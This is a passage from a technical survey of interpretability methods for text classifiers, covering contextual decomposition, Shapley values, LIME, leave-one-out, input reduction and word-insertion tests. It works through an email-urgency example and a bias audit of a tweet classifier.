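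*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) instead measures interactions from gradients, by applying integrated gradients to its own output. The paper compares two models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2 percent confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 percent confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

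The two definitions can give different sizes for the same interaction. For the product $x_1x_2$ with values 2 and 3, the difference formula with a baseline of zero for both inputs assigns the whole output of 6 to the interaction. The method of Janizek and colleagues assigns 3 to the interaction and 1.5 to each input separately.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues developed contextual decomposition to score a phrase inside an LSTM without deleting anything. The analyst picks a run of neighbouring words, and the method splits every hidden state and cell state into two parts:

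$$h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t,\qquad c_t=\beta^c_t+\gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts involve at least one word outside it. Both start at zero, and the method updates them at each token in four steps.

1. **Separate what enters each gate.** The input gate applies $\sigma$ to a sum of four terms: one from the current word, one from $\beta_{t-1}$, one from $\gamma_{t-1}$ and a constant. The forget gate and the candidate have the same structure.
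2. **Divide the output of the curved function.** Since $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$ isn't $\tanh(y_1)+\tanh(y_2)$, the method adds the terms in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. For two terms,

$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\right]+\tfrac12\left[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\right]$$

If the phrase contributes 2 and the other words contribute 1, the output of 0.995 divides into 0.599 for the phrase and 0.396 for the other words. The same method works for $\sigma$, and results improved when the constant always came first.

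3. **Multiply out the products.** Suppose an input gate of 0.6 consists of 0.3 from the phrase, 0.2 from other words and 0.1 from the constant, and a candidate of 0.9 consists of 0.5 from the phrase and 0.4 from other words. Their product is 0.54. The phrase gets 0.3 × 0.5 plus 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.20. The other 0.34 goes to $\gamma$, because each of those terms involves an outside word. The forget gate's product with the old cell state works the same way.
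4. **Update the states.** Adding the two phrase parts gives $\beta^c_t$. The method divides $\tanh(c_t)$ as in step 2 and multiplies both parts by the whole output gate, since splitting that gate brought no improvement.

After the last token, the phrase's score is $w\cdot\beta_T$, where $w$ holds the final layer's weights for the class. The interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts. Relevance propagation assigns no relevance to gates. Contextual decomposition assigns the product of a gate and its signal to the phrase when both come from the phrase, so it can capture how "ignore" closes the gate on "deadline".

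#### Results on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs trained on film reviews (87.2 percent accurate) and Yelp reviews (95.4 percent). They compared word scores with the weights of a simple word-counting model. They also measured how well phrase scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). For this test they used film reviews containing a phrase that made up between one third and two thirds of the review and had the opposite sentiment to the whole. The table includes cell decomposition, an earlier method from Murdoch and Szlam's *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017).

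| Method | Correlation of word scores, film | Correlation of word scores, Yelp | Separation of phrases, film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Blanking the word or phrase | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |

Contextual decomposition's advantage is clearest for phrases. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Its interaction scores also clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting".

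Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87 percent of the positive phrases. These scores aren't necessarily wrong, because a compliment followed by "but" may lower the score of that review. The comparison tests for what a phrase would contribute without its surroundings, and it uses people's labels as the standard rather than the LSTM's behaviour.

### Merging words into larger groups

A 100-word email contains 5,050 runs of neighbouring words, too many to read. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, build a small tree of phrases instead. Their program scores every word using a version of contextual decomposition extended to other kinds of network, and selects the highest-scoring words. It then extends each selected word by one neighbour and ranks these candidates by how much the extension changes the score. It keeps the top candidates,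 extends them in turn, and stops once it has selected every word.

For "not very good", the tree shows "very" and "good" merging into a strongly positive phrase, which turns negative when "not" is added. The tree can also show where a model makes a mistake. In one misclassified review, the LSTM scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about the cast failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. Both scores were reasonable, and the error appeared only when the two phrases merged. Because groups grow one neighbour at a time, two distant words can appear together only in a group that includes everything between them.

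Singh and colleagues tested the trees on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class. The students saw explanations from two sentiment models and had to pick the more accurate model. The team had damaged one of the models by scrambling a quarter of its weights. The students did better than chance only with the trees and with plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between those two wasn't statistically significant. In a second task, the students ranked the trees highest for making them trust the model, which is weak evidence that the trees are correct.

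Jin and colleagues found a flaw in both methods. In the formula for $L(y_1)$, the phrase's share depends on $y_2$, which comes from the other words, so the "phrase alone" part changes with its surroundings. Their alternative, sampling and occlusion, uses a language model to replace up to ten words near the phrase. It measures how much the score changes when the phrase is blanked, and averages this over 20 replacements. They compared phrase scores with people's ratings of the same phrases from film reviews:

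| Method | Correlation, LSTM | Correlation, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Singh and colleagues' version | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Blanking the phrase in its original text | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Giving the model only the phrase | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |

On the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone did as well as the new method and better than either decomposition, so it is worth trying first. But a score averaged over different surrounding text describes the phrase in general. Explaining why a particular email scored 2.1 requires the text that actually surrounds the phrase in that email.

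### Long texts and language models

Later work looks for interactions in large language models by running them on many partly masked copies of a text. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) expresses a model's confidence as a sum of AND effects, which apply only when all the words in a set are present, and OR effects, which apply when at least one is. The two deadlines would be a single OR effect of 1. An idiom works as an AND effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example of "green hand", where the two words together suggest a beginner.

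The main obstacle is the number of possible sets of words. *SPEX* (2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few matter. In one text of 128 sentences, it correctly identified the three that people had marked as jointly relevant. It still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It masks random sets of words, records the outputs, fits decision trees to predict those outputs, and reads the interactions off the trees. The result predicted the models' outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than single-word weights did.

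ProxySPEX works because large interactions usually come with large effects for their subsets. This is partly because, in the mathematical form it uses, a pure AND effect also produces terms for each of its words. Large terms for "green" and "hand" therefore wouldn't mean that either word suggests a beginner by itself. The random masks remove about half the words, so the accuracy figures apply to the model's behaviour on heavily damaged text.

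*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applies contextual decomposition to transformers, but uses it to trace how internal components contribute to one another.

### From single texts to a list for the whole model

Murdoch and Szlam looked for phrases that contribute strongly wherever they occur. They start from the fact that an LSTM's final cell state is a sum with one term per word:

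$$c_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t,\qquad e_t=\Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}f_s\Big)\odot i_t\odot g_t$$

Each $e_t$ is the content that word $t$ added, reduced by every later forget gate. The importance of word $t$ for class $k$ is then

$$m_{k,t}=\exp\Big(w_k\cdot\Big(o_T\odot\Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{s\le t}e_s\Big)-\tanh\Big(\sum_{s<t}e_s\Big)\Big]\Big)\Big)$$

A word with a value of 1 doesn't change the class score. Multiplying the values for all the words gives the exponential of the class score, so a word with a value of 1.5 raises the class's odds by half, other things being equal. For a phrase, the program multiplies its words' values and averages the product over every occurrence of the phrase. It does this for both classes, then divides one average by the other.

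Scoring every phrase would take too long, so the search first collects runs of consecutive words that each have a value above 1.1 for the same class and then ranks only those. On Yelp, it found "definitely come back again" for positive reviews and "worst customer service ever" for negative ones.

The ranked list also works as a classifier. The program goes down the list until a phrase matches the review, and returns that phrase's class. This table gives the percentage of reviews that each classifier labeled correctly:

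| Classifier | Yelp | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| Rules from the scores above | 86.5 | 76.2 |
| Rules from a version without forget gates | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 |

These figures measure agreement with the true labels, not with the LSTM. With two classes, they imply that the main set of rules matched the LSTM's prediction on between 82 and 91 percent of Yelp reviews and between 64 and 89 percent of film reviews. In a question-answering task about films, rules that matched patterns such as "written by" followed by a name were right 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 80.1 percent for the LSTM.

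#### Summing and averaging

The way an analyst combines word scores can decide which words reach the top. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, study this with anchors, which are words that usually preserve the prediction as long as they stay in place while the rest of the text changes at random. As in keyword tests, counting a word's anchor occurrences favours common words, and dividing by all its occurrences favours rare ones. Their alternative estimates how typical a word is of true anchors:

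$$q_w=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+_w}{\sum A^+}-\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)\frac{A^-_w}{\sum A^-}$$

$A^+_w$ and $A^-_w$ count the word's occurrences as an anchor and as a non-anchor, the sums run over all words, and $\alpha$ is the assumed share of anchors that are genuine. Suppose 1,000 emails that the model calls urgent contain 2,000 anchors and 98,000 other words, and $\alpha$ is 0.5:

| Word | Anchor occurrences | All occurrences | Share that are anchors | $q_w$ |
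|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 100 | 5,000 | 2% | 0.050 |
| immediately | 80 | 120 | 67% | 0.080 |
| subpoena | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.004 |

The word "the" ranks first by count, "subpoena" by share and "immediately" by $q_w$. None of these measures removes topical words. In a detector of spam reviews for toys and games, "Christmas" was one of the top words for spam.

#### What an average hides

Suppose "cancel" adds 1.2 to the score in half the emails that contain it, such as "reply today or I'll cancel", and subtracts 1.0 in the other half, such as "no need to cancel". Its average effect is 0.1, the same as for a word that adds 0.1 in every email, although "cancel" changes individual scores far more. Reporting both the average absolute effect (1.1 for "cancel") and the share of positive cases would distinguish the two words.

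The rules from film reviews failed in this way. "Witty dialogue" is usually praise, but one critic complained that a film treated its source's witty dialogue too casually. "Mess" is usually negative, but another critic called a film a gorgeous, breathtaking mess. The rules misclassified both reviews, which the LSTM classified correctly. An average can also depend on a single text. If a phrase leaves a class's odds unchanged in nine emails and multiplies them by 21 in a tenth, its average multiplier is 3.

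Using longer phrases solves the problem when the decisive words are adjacent, as in "no need to cancel". Otherwise, the analyst can average within groups of similar uses. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate list for each thing a customer might be doing, such as stating which area they want a hotel in.

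Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, use attributions to find groups of similar texts. They represent each text by a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, keep only the five tokens with the highest attribution, and cluster the vectors. To test the method, they trained BERT on film reviews containing made-up words, where certain pairs of those words determined the label. One cluster consisted of exactly the 227 test reviews that contained such a pair and that the model had assigned to one of the classes.

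They then clustered 2,500 real reviews that a BERT model had predicted to be negative. The top tokens in one cluster were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because reviewers had written ratings such as "3/10". Of the reviews in that cluster, 98 percent contained a rating, but the cluster included only half of all the reviews with ratings. Clustering by word statistics or by BERT's final vectors didn't isolate the reviews with ratings.

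The method can also separate uses of the same word. A model for detecting toxic comments gave a toxicity probability of 0.85 to a comment that objected to disrespect towards gay people. Among 487 comments containing "gay", the method found clusters of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" also had high attributions. A single average attribution for "gay" would have mixed these comments with the insults.

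Ebert and colleagues measured attribution by the gradient's length, which has no sign, so they usually clustered texts with the same prediction. Their vectors also ignore word order. "Cancel, don't refund" and "refund, don't cancel" contain the same words and could end up in the same group, even if the model scores them very differently.

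## Removing words and measuring the change in score

An analyst who can run a model but can't see its gradients or gates can still remove a word and check how far the score falls. If $x_{-i}$ is the email without word $i$, the word's leave-one-out importance is

$$f(x)-f(x_{-i})$$

If an email scores 2.1 with "tomorrow" and 0.9 without it, the importance of "tomorrow" is 1.2. A 100-word email takes 101 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each missing word.

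There are several ways to remove a word. Deleting it shortens the text. Setting its vector to zero or replacing it with a special mask token keeps the other words in position. A language model can also replace it with a likely alternative, so that "reply by tomorrow" becomes "reply by email".

### Erasing words from recurrent networks

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film-review sentences and ran three recurrent networks on the result. The networks sorted sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With $S$ for the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, a word's importance is the average, over the sentences that contain it, of

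$$\frac{S_{\text{without}}-S_{\text{with}}}{S_{\text{with}}}$$

The paper's formula reverses the subtraction, but its reported scores fit the version given here. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, 32 in an ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in a simple recurrent network. Li and colleagues suggest that gates help an LSTM focus on words that express sentiment.

The formula may explain part of that gap, because it divides by a number close to zero when the network is nearly certain. Erasing a word gives an importance of 68 if the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.50, but only 1.4 if it drops from 0.60 to 0.30. A more confident network can therefore produce much larger importance values without relying more on the word. The change in raw score is less sensitive to the network's confidence.

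Some words had negative importance, which means the network scored the correct class higher without them. Examples are "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", and "bonehead" in praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". These scores help find mistakes because they concern the correct class rather than the predicted one.

Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision:

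$$\min_D |D|\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{label}(x \text{ without } D)\neq \mathrm{label}(x)$$

Trying every set of words is impossible for a long text, so they trained a second network to choose the words by trial and error. The network received a reward of $1/|D|$ if the label changed and nothing otherwise, so changing the label by removing two words gave 0.5 and by removing four gave 0.25. A penalty for switching between keeping and removing neighbouring words favoured removing whole phrases.

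Li and colleagues tried this search on hotel reviews, with models that predicted separate ratings for value, rooms, service and location. The search often found phrases about the aspect being rated. It removed more words for a bidirectional LSTM than for a network with attention over words and sentences, and some of those words concerned other aspects. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the attention network was the better model. That may be right, since the LSTM predicted only 30 to 51 percent of the ratings correctly, depending on the aspect. But the search is approximate, so a long list of words can also mean that it missed a shorter one.

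### When either of two words is enough

Leave-one-out can miss redundant words, like the two deadlines in the earlier example. Suppose an email's score is 1 if it contains "urgent", "immediately" or both, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each has an importance of 0 because removing either one leaves the score at 1, so an analyst relying on this method would drop both from the list of candidates. The search for the smallest set would return the pair.

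#### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text. "Urgent" raises the score from 0 to 1 when it comes before "immediately" and adds nothing when it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so each word gets 0.5. For a text of $n$ words, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right]$$

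where $S$ runs over all sets of the other words and $f(S)$ is the score with only those words present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

The exact calculation takes $2^n$ runs, or about $10^{30}$ for a 100-word email. Sarpong and Commey call it generally infeasible above 20 features, which already require about a million runs. Random orders give an estimate instead. Each order takes about 100 runs and yields one value for every word. With 200 orders, or about 20,000 runs, the estimate for "urgent" would have a standard error of about 0.035.

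*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee prove there that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three requirements. The shares must add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

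They also asked people to divide the credit in small examples. In one, three men answer quiz questions and win a dollar for each correct answer by the best player. They get five, four and none right, so they win $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Leave-one-out gives $1, $0 and $0, because without the best player the others would still have won $4. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested, which did not include leave-one-out. This is evidence that people find the Shapley division fair, but it doesn't show whether Shapley values predict the effect of an edit.

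The two methods can even assign opposite signs to the same feature. In another of their examples, a sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1, while the leave-one-out importance of each is −3.

#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single text. Their method, LIME, makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and looks for word weights that predict the scores. It chooses the weights $w$ to minimize

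$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_iz_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if copy $z$ contains word $i$ and 0 if not, $w_0$ is a constant, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. Copies with fewer missing words count for more, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls as its distance from the original grows. LIME also limits how many words can have a nonzero weight, to keep the explanation readable. The analyst chooses the number of copies, and each copy requires one run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in a timing example.

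When two words are redundant, the weights LIME gives them depend on how much it counts copies far from the original email. There are four versions of the email, counting the original: one has both words, two have only one of them, and one has neither. If all four count equally, each word gets a weight of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. If the full email counts 1, the copies missing one word count 0.5 each, and the copy missing both counts 0.1, then each word's weight falls to 0.2. If the copy missing both counts 0, both weights are 0, because the fit uses only the texts that leave-one-out uses.

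LIME's usual settings therefore don't give Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee worked out the settings that do, which are the basis of their Kernel SHAP method. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $n$ words must count

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

and there must be no limit on the number of words. For a 100-word email, all the copies with 99 words together count 1, while all the copies with 50 words together count only 0.04. Nearly complete and nearly empty texts thus dominate the result.

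| Method | Runs for a 100-word email | Credit for "urgent" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 0 | How far would the score fall if only this word were missing? |
| Shapley values | About $10^{30}$ exactly, or about 100 per random order | 0.5 | How much does this word add, averaged over all orders? |
| LIME | One per copy, often thousands | 0 to 0.5 in the cases above | Which sum of word weights best predicts the scores of similar texts with words missing? |

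Leave-one-out is the right choice for an analyst who wants to know what one edit will do. Shapley values are better for listing candidate words, because they don't miss words that can replace each other.

LIME can also reveal features that an analyst wouldn't expect. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The influential words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training texts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

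### Texts the model was never trained on

The main objection to all these methods is that removing words produces texts unlike any the model was trained on. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, give the example of "It's a masterpiece". Removing the last word leaves "It's a", which is ungrammatical. If a sentiment model treats ungrammatical text as negative, deleting almost any word from a positive sentence will lower the score, while deleting words from a negative sentence will barely change it. The changes in score would then reflect the model's response to bad grammar rather than the sentiment of the words.

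Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection more carefully. For a given trained model, removing the word certainly caused the change in score. But the change may depend on things the model never learned from data, and people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned. They imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing any word with the mask token gives the same input, and nothing in training determined how the model should score it. That score depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, yet it is used to calculate every word's importance.

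#### Reducing a question to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that models can behave strangely on texts with words removed. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes a word of low importance for as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, they estimated importance from gradients, which they report selected the same words as leave-one-out.

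"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" tests word removal on answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and labeling SNLI sentence pairs. It removes words only from the question or, for SNLI, from the second sentence. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to just "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

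People could not do the same. The table gives their accuracy in percent on the full and reduced texts (for questions about a paragraph, it is an F1 score):

| Task | Average words left | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 81 | 32 |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76 | 41 |
| Sentence pairs, first implies second | 1.5 | 76 | 28 |
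| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 1.5 | 76 | 61 |
| Sentence pairs, neither | 1.5 | 55 | 53 |

The 1.5 words are an average over all sentence pairs. On most tasks, people showed little preference between a reduced text and one with random words removed.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the models' overconfidence on meaningless input. In one example, the paragraph described where two football teams practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The gradient measure ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question, and removing it barely changed the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out would be correct to give the word little importance here, because the fault lies in the model. Rankings can also change suddenly, as in another question where removing one supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from most important to least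 important.

Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. A different model, given 150 of the reduced SNLI sentences, made the same prediction 81 percent of the time. One network's random starting weights can't easily explain that agreement. The leftover words may be clues to the label that both models learned from the same data, as "nobody" is for contradiction. Under either explanation, a word that is enough to preserve a prediction on its own may not have driven the prediction in the full text.

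### Replacing words with likely alternatives

One reply to the objection is to fill the gap with words that could plausibly appear there. Harbecke and Alt use BERT to suggest replacements and average the model's output over them:

$$f(x_{-i})\approx\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{-i})\,f(x \text{ with } v \text{ in place of word } i)$$

where $p(v\mid x_{-i})$ is the probability of word $v$ given the rest of the text. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, do almost the same, but measure the change in log-odds. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", a sentiment model's probability for "positive" was 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered it to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "not" lowered the probability to 0.457, but "not" had only a 0.2 percent chance of appearing there, so it hardly affects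 the average.

Trying BERT's whole vocabulary as replacements takes more than 30,000 model runs for each word in the text. Kim and colleagues save time by skipping candidates with a probability below 0.00001. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 replacements at random for each word, which would mean 10,000 runs for a 100-word email.

The choice between deletion and replacement changes the explanation considerably. Harbecke and Alt found an average correlation between the two sets of word scores of 0.60 for sentence pairs, 0.52 for film reviews and only 0.25 for judging grammar. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only replacement gave "forced" a high score. BERT's replacements included "warm" and "beautiful", either of which made the model classify the review as positive. Replacement compares "forced" with these alternatives, so part of its score comes from them.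 Replacement can also understate a word's importance. In "as soon as possible", a language model will nearly always restore "possible", so the word would score near zero even if the urgency model relied on it.

The evidence that replacement works better is mixed. Kim and colleagues replaced the supposedly most important words in 700 film-review sentences and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. Their method did slightly better than zero vectors, averaging 0.497 against 0.528 (lower is better), but the test used the same kind of BERT replacement as the method. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and checked how often the transformers BERT and RoBERTa still predicted the correct label. Using the mask token and blocking attention to the missing words worked best. Averaging over likely replacements was often more than 10 points worse.

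They treat lower accuracy as a sign that the text is less familiar to the model. This is doubtful when words are replaced, because a fluent new sentence can have a different meaning, and the old label may then be wrong. The mask token also has an advantage in these transformers because it was part of their original training. It would have no such advantage in an LSTM trained without it, so the result doesn't show which method the analyst should use for the urgency model.

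### Training the model on incomplete texts

Another response is to train the model on incomplete texts as well. Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training text with the same label but with 50 to 95 percent of its tokens missing. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods they retested. They did not retest replacing words with likely alternatives, which would have required too much computation to use in training.

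Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned their models to be uncertain about reduced texts while still predicting the correct answers for full ones. Accuracy on full texts hardly changed. The average length of reduced questions about a paragraph rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on them rose from 32 to 52. Reduced SNLI texts lengthened much less, from 1.5 to 2.2 words. Fine-tuning on texts with random words removed brought no improvement in this experiment.

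These two kinds of training can both discourage a confident answer on a fragment, even though one keeps the original label. Random deletion leaves similar fragments under different labels. If "the invoice and" remains from both urgent and non-urgent emails, the best prediction for it is somewhere between the two labels.

Like adversarial training, both remedies produce a different model, so they suit a company that can train its LSTM this way from the start but not one that has to explain an LSTM already in use.

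### Attributing a language model's answer to sentences

Many companies now use language models that return only text, with no score to compare. Removing words is also expensive when users pay for each run. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by working with whole sentences and training a separate network to do the attribution.

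The method starts with prompts and answers collected from the language model. A network learns to score real pairs as more compatible than mismatched ones, including when parts of the pairs are missing. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences most compatible with a chosen sentence of the answer, while leaving out as many others as possible. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the language model, after which each explanation takes none. The team's version of LIME takes 1,000 queries per prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

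They tested it on short biographies that language models wrote from lists of facts. For each chosen sentence, they ran the model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. Another program judged how strongly each new biography implied the chosen sentence. A larger gap between the two results is better:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.24 | −0.28 |
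| Matching words between facts and answer | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| The language model's own explanation | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Rezaee and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The new method clearly beat random selection, but LIME did better on both models. On two other measures, which reward shared wording, simple word matching beat the new method by a wide margin.

If the language model's token probabilities are available, removing one sentence at a time is a strong alternative. This scored 0.12 on Llama. It takes around 16 runs for a prompt of about 15 sentences, so training the new method would reduce the total number of runs only after about 1,250 prompts.

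Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational rather than causal. Once trained, their network never runs the language model on a changed prompt. A sentence about a courier usually fits an answer about a late delivery, so the network could select that sentence even if it had no effect on the language model's answer.

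## Inserting and rewriting words to test a suspected feature

"Invoice" had the highest z-score in the keyword test, but comparing billing emails with each other couldn't show whether the model uses the word. Suppose the company has two urgency models, A and B. Both score billing emails highly, so the keyword test returns the same list for both, with "invoice" and "overdue" near the top. Model A raises the score of emails that contain "invoice". Model B doesn't use "invoice" but raises the score for "overdue", which billing emails often contain.

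The analyst can tell the models apart by editing 1,000 billing emails and averaging the change in score over all of them:

| Edit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "invoice" with "parcel" | −0.20 | 0 |
| Delete "overdue" | 0 | −0.20 |

This average understates a word's effect in the emails that contain it, because the edit changes nothing in the rest. If 500 of the emails contain "invoice", the edit lowers A's score by an average of 0.40 in those emails. If only 250 contain "overdue", deleting it lowers B's score by an average of 0.80 in those. The analyst should therefore also report how many emails each edit changed.

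Both edits do more than remove the suspected word. "Parcel" is a delivery word, so if model A lowers the score for delivery words, part of the 0.20 comes from adding "parcel". Trying "document" and "letter" as well would show whether this happens. Deleting "overdue" from "my refund is overdue" leaves a fragment, so it is worth also trying a replacement such as "pending".

### Adding a word to texts that lack it

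The analyst can also run the test in reverse by inserting "invoice" into emails that don't contain it. Insertion can detect features that removal misses. If an email contains two deadlines, removing one may not change the score because the other remains, but adding a deadline to an email that has none raises the score. But insertion can miss a word that affects the score only in combination with others. For example, adding "hand" to an email has no special effect if the model responds only to "green hand".

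In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) inserted words to check a surprising result about a classifier of tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. The classifier sorts tweets into aggression, loss and other, so that outreach workers can step in before an online dispute turns violent. Zhong and colleagues worried that wrongly labeling a tweet as aggression could help criminalize young Black and Latino people.

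The classifier is a convolutional network, which detects single words and pairs of adjacent words wherever they occur. Zhong and colleagues calculated leave-one-out scores for the 419 tweets it had labeled as aggression. "Dead" and many curse words were influential, as expected. The words "a" and "on" are not signs of aggression, but "a" was the most influential word in 15 tweets and one of the top two in 32, while "on" was the most influential in 24 and one of the top two in 51. The team also found that the classifier relied on "into" and "of", and concluded that it relied heavily on such words more than 10 percent of the time.

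Leave-one-out rankings can be unstable, so the team removed the least influential word from each tweet and ranked the remaining words again. The top word still ranked first in 379 of the 419 tweets and second in 33, so instability doesn't explain the result.

They then inserted "a" or "on" into the labeled tweets, using a language model trained on about a million tweets from the same community to find the most natural position in each. From about 7,000 candidates for each word, they kept the 800 in which the insertion sounded most natural. Inserting "a" changed the prediction from non-aggression to aggression in about 3 percent of these tweets, and inserting "on" in about 5 percent. These shares are small, but both words are so common that a classifier running on millions of tweets could mislabel tens of thousands.

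The insertions were plausible but not perfect. Experts on the community's language saw 18 edited and 18 real tweets and correctly identified 25 of the 36 as edited or real. They rated 7 of the edited tweets as natural, 8 as awkward and 3 as nonsensical, while they rated 14 of the real tweets as natural, 1 as awkward and 3 as nonsensical. Awkwardness alone probably didn't cause the changes in prediction, because inserting "do" in the same way changed fewer than one prediction in 800.

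#### What a keyword list would have missed

Deleting function words from a keyword list would have removed both "a" and "on", but a complete list would have misled an analyst in another way. Zhong and colleagues ran a regression that predicts the aggression label from the words in a tweet, and tested the effect of inserting some of the words with positive weights. The table compares each word's weight with the number of predictions, out of 800, that changed when the word was inserted. The counts are averages over several training runs, and are given for the convolutional network and for an older classifier for the same task, a support vector machine.

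| Inserted word | Weight in the regression | Changed predictions, convolutional network | Changed predictions, older classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| basically | 1.67 | 3.6 | 206.1 |
| into | 1.18 | 21.7 | 117.7 |
| on | 0.85 | 36.0 | 121.0 |
| a | 0.57 | 26.6 | 44.2 |
| of | 0.07 | 19.2 | 36.8 |
| do | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

These two classifiers are a real counterpart to models A and B. "Basically" has twice the weight of "on". It changes far more predictions than "on" in the older classifier, but only a tenth as many as "on" in the convolutional network. Across all the words the team tested, those with larger weights tend to change more predictions in the older classifier, but not in the convolutional network. The regression describes the labels, and the two classifiers learned different things from them.

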